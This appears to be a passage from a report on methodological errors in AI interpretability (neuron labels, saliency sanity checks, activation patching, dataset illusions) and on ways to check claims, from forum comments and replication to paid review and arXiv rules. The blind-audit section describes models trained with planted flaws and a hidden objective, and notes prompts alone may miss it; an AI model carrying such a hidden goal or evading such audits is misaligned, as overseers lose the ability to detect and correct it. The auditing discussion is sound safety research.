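The real rate can be well above 5%. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, measured it by showing people sets of ten sentences and asking whether each set had a pattern. Some sets strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, some strongly activated a random direction, and the rest were random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether it was random.

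| Ten sentences | Sets judged | Both people saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Even when two people had to agree on each pattern, a 14% rate would produce 140 false discoveries from 1,000 meaningless units. A person working alone would have seen a pattern in about a third of the random sets of sentences. Neurons produced patterns much more often than random sentences did, but no more often than random directions, so the patterns are no evidence that neurons are special.

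Running many statistical tests without correcting for their number can produce false findings. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. They had tested many spots without this correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a copy of BERT with random weights. Several of its activation patterns correlated with whether a film review was positive, using the usual threshold of a less than 5% probability of getting such a result by chance. The simplest correction divides that 5% by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, each result would have to meet a threshold of 0.005%, and the correlations would probably not meet it, according to the paper.

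To test units that people judge by eye, the researcher has a computer pick 100 at random, writes down beforehand what will count as coherent, mixes in some random sets, and reports every result. The researcher can also use the random sets to correct the pass rate. If every coherent unit passes and 14% of the others do too, about 77% of units are coherent when 80% pass, but only 7% are when 20% pass.

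Turner's forum post on steering, which relied on a few striking continuations, had this weakness.

### Labels that ignore rarity

Suppose a concept occurs in one token in 10,000, and a unit fires on 95% of those tokens and on 1% of the others. In a million tokens, it fires correctly 95 times and wrongly 9,999 times. Its recall is 95%, but its precision is 0.9%. A tester who tries 100 tokens with the concept and 100 without it will see 95 correct firings and one wrong one, and report a precision of 99%.

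Accuracy also hides the problem. This unit classifies about 99% of the million tokens correctly, but a unit that never fired would classify about 99.99% of them correctly. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) therefore uses F1, which combines precision and recall, instead of accuracy. This unit's F1 would be about 2%.

OpenAI's GPT-4 labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL are a published example. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 labels with high scores and tested each in both directions. First they had GPT-3.5 write sentences with words that fit the label. On average, the neuron fired on 64% of these words. Then they searched a large collection of text for words that made the neuron fire, and the label fitted only half of them. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but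 missed "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. (Huang and colleagues call the 64% precision and the 50% recall, the reverse of the usage above, because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron.)

The labels had scored well because OpenAI tested each on five texts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If "2001" appears in one text in 1,000, five random texts have about a 0.5% chance of including it, so the test will almost never catch the mistake.

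*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, a peer-reviewed paper, tested 18 ways of scoring labels. A good score should fall when a label covers too much and when it covers too little. Only five passed both tests, including F1 and ordinary correlation. When half of the sample consisted of top-activating examples, correlation detected an overly broad label for only about 60% of neurons. Measures missed overly broad labels mainly because the concepts were rare. When concepts covered more than a tenth of the inputs, nearly all of the measures detected such labels.

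A label can be tested by measuring its precision and recall on ordinary text, but this takes a lot of text when the concept appears only 100 times in a million tokens. Huang and colleagues' two-sided method takes less work. It checks what share of a random sample of the unit's firings fit the label, and how many texts in a separate set that fits the label make the unit fire. The second check alone would miss a label that is too narrow. For example, if a neuron fires on all cats, the label "black cats" would pass because the neuron fires on every black cat.

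Such tests are sometimes wrong too. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight features with label scores above 0.9 that did not fire on any of the new texts written to fit them. For three of these, the cause may be how the new texts began. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reviewed 100 explanations that a judge model had scored zero. It attributed 43.5% of the failures to poor automatic labels, which the judge had used as the right answers, and another 11% to the judge itself.

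### No null case

A null case is one where an interpretability method should find nothing, such as a network that has learned nothing. The best-known use of a null case is to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) argued that if a map explains what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed.

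"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what a model has learned. The first replaces a trained model's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and makes a new map at each step. The second trains a model on images with shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of a properly trained model. If a map for a medical scan looks the same when the model was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

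Gradient maps, the simplest kind, show how much a small change in each pixel would alter the model's output. These maps and those from GradCAM changed, as they should, when layers of the model were randomized. But two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave almost the same maps however many layers were random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using any model.

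Other methods produced maps that looked similar after the model's weights were randomised, even though the scores had changed. Some methods multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness. Take a model that adds up two pixels with weights of 3 and 2, and an image in which the first pixel is black (0) and the second white (1). The map is (3 × 0, 2 × 1) = (0, 2), which highlights the white pixel. With random weights of −1 and −4, it becomes (0, −4). If the picture shows only the size of each number, the white pixel still stands out. Similarly, Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in such maps after randomising several blocks of layers, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original at all.

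A method that fails this test may still be useful for some purposes. The result depends partly on the data and the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the correct object for the trained model and gave a visibly different map for a random model.

A probe on a language model needs to be compared with the same kind of probe on a model with random weights, as well as with guessing. Suppose a probe for positive reviews is right 85% of the time on a trained model and 75% on the same model with random weights. Guessing would give 50%, but the model's training accounts for only 10 of the 35 extra points, because even random weights pass on information about which words are in the text. Sparse autoencoders have also scored well on random networks.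 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing the null case to suit the question. For example, random weights show whether training mattered, while a partly trained model can show when a mechanism appeared. Neither comparison would expose deliberate deception of the kind Slack and colleagues used against LIME and SHAP.

### Correlation taken for cause

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To learn whether a component affects the output, researchers have to change it, and the usual method is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

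1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the activation of one component, k, with its value from the clean run.

The score of the component is

score(k) = F(corrupted prompt with k restored) − F(corrupted prompt)

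where F measures how strongly the model favours the clean answer, "Paris". Researchers repeat the third run for every component and rank the scores.

The ranking of components depends on the metric F. Two common choices are the probability of "Paris" and the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose the model can answer only "Paris", "Rome" or "Europe". Restoring component A raises the logit of "Paris" by 2, while restoring component B lowers the logit of "Rome" by 3.

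| Run | Logits (Paris, Rome, Europe) | Logit difference | Score | Probability of Paris | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 1, 3, 2 | −2 | – | 9% | – |
| A restored | 3, 3, 2 | 0 | 2 | 42% | 33 points |
| B restored | 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 3 | 24% | 15 points |

B ranks first by logit difference, and A ranks first by probability. Neither measure is wrong. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) generally prefer the logit difference but warn that a patch that merely damages the model can score well by lowering the wrong answer's logit. Checking the two logits separately would show that B does not raise the logit for "Paris".

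Zhang and Nanda found such differences in real models when they revisited a peer-reviewed study of GPT-2 Small. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should predict "Mary". The original study had found two attention heads that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found both when they measured logit difference, but missed one when they measured probability. In their corrupted run, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than that. A head had to score below −0.027 to stand out, and the missed head scored −0.022.

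How researchers corrupt the prompt matters as much. A well-known 2022 paper corrupted prompts by adding random noise to a landmark's name, and concluded that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts mainly in its early and middle layers. Zhang and Nanda saw a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but it mostly disappeared when they swapped in another landmark instead. They suspect that noise disrupts the model because such inputs were absent from its training, though they do not call the earlier result an illusion. Nanda was working independently at the time, so this check on academic research came partly from outside academia.

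The choice of prompts also limits what patching can find. If the two prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching can find components that distinguish the two people. It will miss components that detect a question about political leaders, because they do the same thing in both runs.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by copying a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the right answer disappears. The two methods can give different results. Breaking one component has no effect if another is enough to produce "Paris", and restoring one has no effect if both are necessary. Some models also have backup components that take over when another fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the effect of breaking a component, so this test would reveal only about 30% of the component's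 normal contribution.

To test a causal claim, researchers can repeat the intervention with other measures, other corrupted prompts and both directions of patching, and check that the results are much the same. Many published circuits might fail this test. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that rewording the same prompts can produce substantially different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that a component's importance varies from prompt to prompt even when researchers calculate it exactly. Some of this variation may be real, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that the circuits for the John-and-Mary task fall into families according to the type of prompt. But the variation can also mislead experts. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about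 the same mechanism. A third paper showed that each was partly right and that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

### Illusions that vanish on new data

The text that most activates a neuron can support different labels in different datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues found this with neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. Among about 164,000 questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list on its own would have supported a confident label. Across four datasets, the neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

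The explanation is partly geometric. Suppose BERT represents each sentence by two numbers, and the neuron's activation equals the first. The Quora questions with the highest first number might all be near (3, 5), where BERT puts questions about songs, and the Wikipedia sentences might be near (3, −5), where it puts dates. The neuron's activation is about 3 for both. The sentences in each list resemble one another because they are neighbours in BERT's activation space, which means they are also close in the second number, even though it has no effect on the neuron.

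In any one dataset, for between 23% and 30% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four datasets, though this was still far more than chance would produce. Bolukbasi and colleagues concluded that BERT has some directions with a general meaning, which are hard to identify from the top ten sentences.

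The test for an interpretability illusion is to repeat the analysis on several kinds of text and to look at moderate activations as well as the highest. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its prompts from at least two sources for this reason, but acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text. On LessWrong, testingthewaters raised the same question about Goodfire's companion paper to Cammarata's essay.

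Causal experiments can also mislead. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe researchers who changed a model's activations along a direction that looked right and got the expected behaviour. The researchers then got the same behaviour from an orthogonal direction, so the experiment had not shown that the model normally relies on either one.

### Do outsiders make these errors more often?

There is no good evidence on whether outside work contains more or fewer of these errors than academic or frontier-lab work. Most of the examples above come from universities, OpenAI and Google, but that doesn't show that outsiders are more careful, because people are more likely to check famous work. The same mistake in an obscure forum post can go unnoticed for years.

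Lin and Liu's audit shows that formal review does not remove the problem. They examined ten papers from leading conferences and from Anthropic's own site, and none had a section setting out the assumptions behind any causal claims. Five treated a good score on some measure as support for a causal claim without explaining why it would be. A follow-up of 30 papers found no section on assumptions either, but its two judges read only titles, abstracts and basic details, and they disagreed in 43% of cases about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

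Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand and did not compare insiders with outsiders. A missing section also doesn't prove that a paper's conclusion is wrong. A fair comparison would apply the same tests to random claims from both groups, with judges who did not know who had made each claim.

### A reader's checklist

These questions apply to both forum posts and company announcements. A missing answer is a reason to treat the claim as a hypothesis, though it may still be true.

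1. What did the authors measure, and is the headline about the same thing?
2. How many units did they inspect, and did they choose the examples at random?
3. What share of the unit's firings on ordinary text fit the label, and how often does the unit fire when the label fits?
4. What does the method find in a random network, a random direction or shuffled data?
5. If they say a component causes something, did they change it, and does the result survive another measure and another prompt?
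6. Does the result hold on a different kind of text?

OpenAI's neuron labels are a good example because Huang and colleagues have audited them. OpenAI said that a score of at least 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which covers only its strongest activations. A reader who sees "days of the week" on a neuron's page will probably think the label describes more than that.

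About 1,700 neurons scored that high, or 0.6% of the roughly 300,000 with labels. Huang and colleagues drew their 300 at random from this group, so their results describe OpenAI's best labels, not typical ones. The answers to the third question were the 50% and 64% already given, which combine into an F1 of 0.56. When they paired labels with random neurons as a control, F1 fell to zero, so the labels do contain information about their neurons, even though they are often wrong.

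The labels did worst on the causal question. For a neuron labelled as responding to years, Huang and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about another year. If the neuron represented the year, the model's answer should have changed to match. Across tasks like this, they found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role their labels suggested. The researchers used newly written sentences as well as existing text, which partly answers the sixth question, but only for GPT-2 XL.

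The audit does not contradict OpenAI's carefully worded claim, because it did not test whether the labels fit the top activations. The labels are a reasonable way to find neurons worth studying, but they give no good reason to start by switching off the "days of the week" neuron if the goal is to stop the model from mentioning Thursdays.

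## Who could check claims made outside peer review

Huang and colleagues had no duty to audit OpenAI's neuron labels, and the audit took skilled work. Most interpretability claims never get that kind of scrutiny, and the shortage is getting worse because AI tools have made research much quicker to write than to check.

### More papers than moderators can read

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. In September 2026 it received 40,363, so the number took eight years to double and then only two years to double again. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that the September submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. arXiv responded with a stopgap. Since 1 October 2026, each person can submit two papers a month and have three active at any time.

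arXiv depends on volunteer moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told the public in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors send in many poor papers and use up much of the moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

The limit did not reduce submissions in its first month. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the limit's effect, but the blogger telescoper (2026) immediately noticed a way round it. The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to co-authors, so a group of five could still submit ten papers a month by taking turns.

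arXiv had already tightened its rules several times. Its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review, as The Decoder reported. Since January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Before that, an email address from a reputable institution was enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Most hobbyists never had such an address, so the change mainly takes away an advantage that academics had over them. In May, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who clearly had not checked what a language model wrote for them. Research integrity experts welcomed the bans but doubted that arXiv could enforce them at scale (Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026)). SocArXiv, a preprint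 server for the social sciences, went further and turned away papers about AI models for about three months, as its director Cohen (2026) explains.

Some of these rules slow down critics more than the people they criticise. A startup can announce a result on its own website in minutes, but a critic who responds with a position paper has to get it through peer review before arXiv will host it.

LessWrong's moderators have a related problem with newcomers who do interpretability experiments largely through a chatbot, then post on LessWrong because the chatbot suggested it. The moderators have the impression that most of these people are sincere and that their code may well run. The test is usually the weak part. For example, someone might edit a model's activations, ask the model a few simple questions in English, and treat the answers as evidence. Such a post takes longer to judge than obvious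 nonsense because the experiment did happen, and only an experienced reader can see that it measured nothing.

### Two reviewed papers that disagreed

More reviewers would help, but reviewed papers can still contradict each other. Lan and colleagues describe two that do, by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024). Both teams studied small networks that learn a group operation, a rule for combining two things of one kind into a third. One example is shuffling five cards, which can be done in 120 ways. Doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to name that single shuffle.

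Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues concluded that it sorts the shuffles into blocks, such as the 24 that put a particular card on top, and works out the answer from many overlapping blocks. Both procedures give correct answers, so researchers cannot tell from the network's accuracy which one it uses.

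Reviewers had approved each of the two papers based on its own measurements. A reviewer judges one manuscript at a time and usually lacks the time and data to rerun a rival's experiment. Wilson Wu and colleagues reconciled the two accounts in 2025. Sorting this out took about two years, even for a network far simpler than any chatbot.

### Comments and repeat experiments

The people who built the AI Alignment Forum thought a forum was more promising than a journal because they expected faster and more thorough review. They have sometimes been right. For example, two commenters on nostalgebraist's logit lens post suggested a comparison that changed one of its findings. Comments require only readers' time, and they can address a company's blog post whether or not the company wants a review.

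Forum comments are a weak check on posts that get little attention. *An Alignment Journal features and policies*, a plan for a new journal, describes feedback on forums as very uneven, with deep expert review mostly limited to the most popular work. The test of Cammarata's claims on 23 models, for example, received no comments. Comments are also better at catching some errors than others, since a reader can see that a post lacks a baseline but not that a script loaded the wrong layer.

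Someone has to rerun the experiment to find errors of that kind. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, a group that aims to produce open replications of interpretability and AI safety research in one place. A replication group repeats the experiments in a paper, preferably one with public code and an open-weight model. It probably needs grants, since few people would pay to learn that somebody else's result is correct. Individual researchers have little reason to do this "cleaning work" for free, because it brings less prestige than a new finding.

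An exact replication can also confirm a misleading result. Rerunning Cunningham and colleagues' 2023 experiments, for example, would not have added the comparison with ordinary probes that they lacked. A replication is therefore much more useful if it adds a comparison that the original left out.

Replication groups also have to be very selective. If two people need a month for each study, a group of six can finish 36 a year. It is most useful to check results that many others already rely on, because a mistake in a widely used method or library can affect hundreds of projects.

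### Benchmarks, planted flaws and prizes

Researchers can submit a method to a shared benchmark, such as MIB or SAEBench, and software scores it on tasks that somebody else chose. Experts, usually funded by salaries or grants, spend a long time building a benchmark, but each later test takes little work. Some benchmarks also have a known right answer. InterpBench, for example, uses partly artificial networks whose circuits its makers know in advance, so a method that finds the wrong circuit fails even if its explanation sounds plausible.

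Benchmarks compare methods and seldom test individual findings. SAEBench can rank sparse autoencoders, but it cannot show whether the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. The top score is also partly luck. If 20 teams submit equally good methods and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of one point, the winner will score about 1.9 points above its true level on average. The organisers can correct for this by retesting the leading methods on data no team has seen.

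A blind audit tests whether people can find something they were not told to look for. The organiser trains a flaw into a model, such as a habit of giving worse advice to users who mention a certain city, and gives the model to teams that do not know what the flaw is. Blind audits are well suited to testing the claim that a method is good for discovery, which is the main remaining defence of sparse autoencoders. In a blind audit Anthropic ran in 2025, three of four teams found the model's hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and had no access to its internals or training data, did not find it.

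That result is encouraging but imprecise. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%, and a skilled team may succeed with a poor method. The exercise would be more informative if several teams tried each method and some of the models had no planted flaw. If every model has a flaw, a team that always reports one will look better than it is. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training.

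Prizes let a sponsor pay only for success and can attract people the sponsor has never heard of. They work best when one clear counterexample would disprove a claim. For example, a company that says its detector misses fewer than 1% of phone numbers could offer money to anyone who finds a type of message on which it misses 10%. If nobody wins, the claim may be true, or the prize may have been too small to interest anyone who could refute it. An independent judge is essential because the sponsor benefits from rejecting entries.

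*An Alignment Journal features and policies* describes plans for awards for published work, such as a paper of the year. These would help readers find good research but would not give anyone a direct reason to look for mistakes.

### Paying reviewers

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on 22 October that a new journal on AI alignment was open to everyone's submissions. It pays its reviewers, which few journals do. One payment schedule in the journal's early plans was

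pay = q(100 + 20p) + 100w + 300s

where p is the number of pages without appendices, w is the number of weeks by which the reviewer beats a four-week deadline, and q is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one. The last term adds $300 if the reviewer also writes a public summary (s = 1). An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, one week early, earns $500 + $100 = $600. An excellent one, two weeks early and with the summary, earns $1,000 + $200 + $300 = $1,500. If a careful review takes 12 hours, $600 comes to $50 an hour, which is less than many of these experts could earn elsewhere but far more than the usual nothing.

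The organisers planned to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers, compared with an estimated $50,000 to $200,000 to produce a typical American research paper. They had already tried paying about $850 per paper for the proceedings of their 2025 conference. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to continue the discussion after the conference. At $3,000 each, reviewing every paper that arXiv received in October would cost about $126 million, so paid review can cover only a small selection.

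The public review summary may be the most useful part of the Alignment Journal's process for outsiders. After ordinary peer review, readers usually learn only that a paper was accepted. The journal publishes a summary with every paper, and under the original plan it covers caveats, weaknesses and links to earlier work. Authors who cannot accept the wording can withdraw the paper, and then no summary appears, so readers get the least information about the claims that reviewers found weakest.

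Donors fund the journal. Its first-year funding came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with extra support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and in-kind help from NTT Research. One senior editor leads a team at Google DeepMind, and one adviser works at OpenAI, though advisers do not normally handle papers. The field is so small that the editors would struggle to find enough experts with no ties to a lab, so their conflict-of-interest rules will matter a good deal.

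The journal will review only some of the research that needs checking. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, the editors reject without review "interpretability results reporting what was found in a model", unless the authors make a formal claim about what such findings can establish. This rule would probably have excluded the original posts on glitch tokens and the logit lens. The editors also decline benchmark papers, and they welcome refutations of published results only if those offer a more general lesson.

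Authors must also put their manuscript on a standard preprint server, so a newcomer who chooses arXiv needs an endorser first. The journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server does not allow. More fundamentally, the journal can review only work that authors submit, and a company that is happy with the reception of its blog post may choose not to submit it.

The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research in public, might evaluate some of this work. In its *Team Discussion* (2026), the team considered whether to cover more technical AI safety without duplicating the new journal. The team was also deciding whether to evaluate an online post by Toby Ord about the limits of a training method, so its reviews need not be limited to formal papers.

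AI reviewers are much cheaper than human ones. Refine.ink, a specialised service, charges $30 to $50 per paper and takes about half an hour, according to *An Alignment Journal features and policies*. At $40 each, reports on all of October's arXiv submissions would cost about $1.7 million. The journal's organisers planned to withhold the AI report until reviewers had written their own, to avoid swaying them. AI reports could also help moderators decide which posts a person should review, but a critique of the text does not replace running the code.

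### A review that never closes

Lan and colleagues propose a website where review continues after publication. Six of the paper's seven authors list the startup Martian among their affiliations. The paper passed peer review and appeared at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology.

On the proposed site, anyone could post a result, including a failed experiment or a partial replication, with its code and evidence. Other people could comment on it, rerun it or continue the work. The site would record who contributed what, so researchers could build a public reputation for checking work, as programmers do by answering questions on Stack Overflow. Reviewers could also remain anonymous.

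The discussions would gradually produce guidelines. If several experiments showed that a certain test exposes false circuits, a user could propose a page recommending that test, and others could argue against it with their own experiments. Lan and colleagues point to MIAME, a biology standard that sets out the minimum researchers must report so that others can interpret and repeat a certain kind of genetic experiment.

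The most original part of the proposal is a record of which claims depend on which others. If later work undermines an assumption, the software would lower the standing of every claim that relies on it and alert the people following those claims. One suggested tool is probabilistic soft logic, which gives statements values between 0 and 1. If a claim needs both A and B, with values a and b, their combined support is

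support = max(0, a + b − 1)

Suppose A is "this feature detects French", with a value of 0.9, and B is "the model uses this feature to choose its next word", with a value of 0.8. Together they give the claim that the feature helps the model write French a support of 0.7. If a new experiment lowers B's value to 0.1, the support falls to zero, and nobody has to remember which papers cited the old result. A system like this could have warned people who used the faulty Llama 3.1 setting in TransformerLens.

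The numbers would look more exact than they are, because somebody has to choose each value, such as 0.9. Lan and colleagues accept this and say that people should verify the values. They also suggest that AI agents could trace long chains of claims and run the code behind them, with people checking for errors.

The site's greatest difficulty is that it had no users at the time of the paper. A better website will not give researchers more time if they are already too busy to comment on LessWrong. Bau Lab already runs a similar project, ARBOR, where people share questions and partial results about models that reason in writing, but it does not focus on verification. People might also treat meeting the guidelines as a substitute for being right. Keeping the guidelines few and easy to revise, as proposed, would reduce this risk but make them less useful to regulators, who need stable rules.

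Martian's role does not make the proposal wrong, but it would be a problem if the company ran the site and decided disputes about competitors such as Goodfire. A nonprofit or a group of universities would be a more credible host.

The table compares the options. The prices for paid and AI review come from the journal's plans, and the other entries are rough judgements.

| Type of check | Speed | Cost | Independence | Claims it can test |
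|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum comments | Hours to days | Readers' free time | Good, though readers often know the authors | Any claim with an error visible in the text |
| Replication group | Weeks to months | Salaries and computing | Good if its donors have no stake | Experiments on public models and data |
| Shared benchmark | Hours, once it exists | High to build, low per test | Good if no team has seen the test data | "This method beats that one" |
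| Blind audit | Days to weeks | A specially trained model and several teams | Good if the organiser has no method to promote | "This method finds unknown problems" |
| Prize | Months, or never | A reward, paid only for success | Depends on the judge | Precise claims that one counterexample can refute |
| Paid journal review | About a month for first reports | About $3,000 per paper | Fair, in a small field | General claims that authors choose to submit |
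| AI review | Half an hour | $30–50 per paper | Depends on who trained and instructed the AI | Errors in reasoning or presentation |
| Continuous-review site | Ongoing | Hosting, moderators and volunteers' time | Depends on the host | Claims that build on earlier ones |

### Closed models and private data

Most of these checks require access to the model. Outsiders don't have that access for Anthropic's experiments on Claude or Goodfire's work inside OpenAI, and nobody outside Rakuten can read the customer messages on which Goodfire tested its detector. It is still worthwhile to try the same method on an open-weight model, because a failure would be a reason to doubt the company's result, even though a success would not show that the result is correct.

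Companies could let outsiders test many claims without giving away a model. Suppose a lab says that it has accurate labels for 90% of the neurons in a private model. It could proceed as follows:

1. The lab fixes its list of labels and publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, which would no longer match if anyone changed a label later.
2. An outside tester picks 100 neurons at random and writes new texts, some that fit each label and some that do not.
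3. The lab runs the texts and returns the activations of those 100 neurons.
4. The tester counts how many labels predicted the activations well enough to meet a standard that both sides agreed beforehand.

If 90 of the 100 labels pass, the share of labels that would pass across the whole model is probably between 83% and 94%. The tester learns almost nothing about the weights. Step 3 is the weak point because a dishonest lab could return invented numbers. To rule that out, the tester or someone else without a stake has to watch the run or do it on the lab's computers, which requires an arrangement like the ones Apollo Research and Transluce have with OpenAI.

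Checking a lab's claim that it has found nothing worrying requires broader access. A random sample of neurons can show whether labels are accurate, but a hidden goal could involve parts of the model that nobody sampled. The 2025 audit suggests that prompts alone may not be enough to find such a goal. Testers would need to run their own experiments on the activations and, ideally, search the training data. Computing costs are a serious obstacle, and Lan and colleagues warn that exhaustive tests of frontier models may be too expensive. The lab can pay for the computing, as OpenAI does for Transluce, provided it does not also choose the tests.

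When a claim rests on private customer data, an independent tester has to work where the data is held. Rakuten could let an outside researcher run several detectors on real messages inside its own systems and publish only the scores. Artificial messages would be easier to share, but a test on them would not show how well the detectors work on real ones. Independent testing on site would also suit a bank's loan applications or a hospital's scans.

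Where a company refuses access altogether, readers have to rely on what it discloses, including any requests for access that it turned down.

### The case against gatekeeping

Any review process rejects some good work. The first posts on the logit lens, glitch tokens and sparse autoencoders were informal or openly preliminary. An editor could reasonably have rejected all three, which would have left the people who later tested and corrected them with nothing to work on.

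Avasthi (2026), who writes about scientific publishing, argues more broadly that arXiv's limit ties the amount of research that enters the record to how much time volunteer moderators have. Someone with good AI tools may now honestly produce more than two papers a month. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, so a newcomer who misunderstands the rules twice has to wait until the next month. The limit should rarely affect a hobbyist who posts twice a year, but the endorsement rule is more of an obstacle because it depends on whom a person knows.

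Having no filter also wastes readers' time. Suppose unknown authors send a forum 1,000 posts, of which 10 are valuable. A reader who picks posts at random will find, on average, one good post in every hundred. Now suppose a moderator spends ten minutes on each post, about 167 hours in total, and rejects 95% of the bad posts but also three of the good ones. About 57 posts remain and seven of them are good, so readers now find a good post in about every eight.

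A forum can recover some of that loss by publishing rejected posts separately, with a short reason for each, so that a patient reader can still find the three. It can also judge posts by their content instead of their author. A moderator could ask newcomers for a baseline, a random sample of results and code that runs. nostalgebraist's post would have met most of that standard, since anyone could run its notebook in a browser, while a post that rests on a chatbot's answers to a few questions would not.

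Newcomers also need different help. Someone who has carefully rediscovered a three-year-old result mostly needs a summary of the literature and a list of open problems, while someone who has never checked whether their measurement means anything needs to start again with the basics. Repeating a known experiment would be good training for both, and some of those repeats would be replications that nobody in the field is currently available to do.
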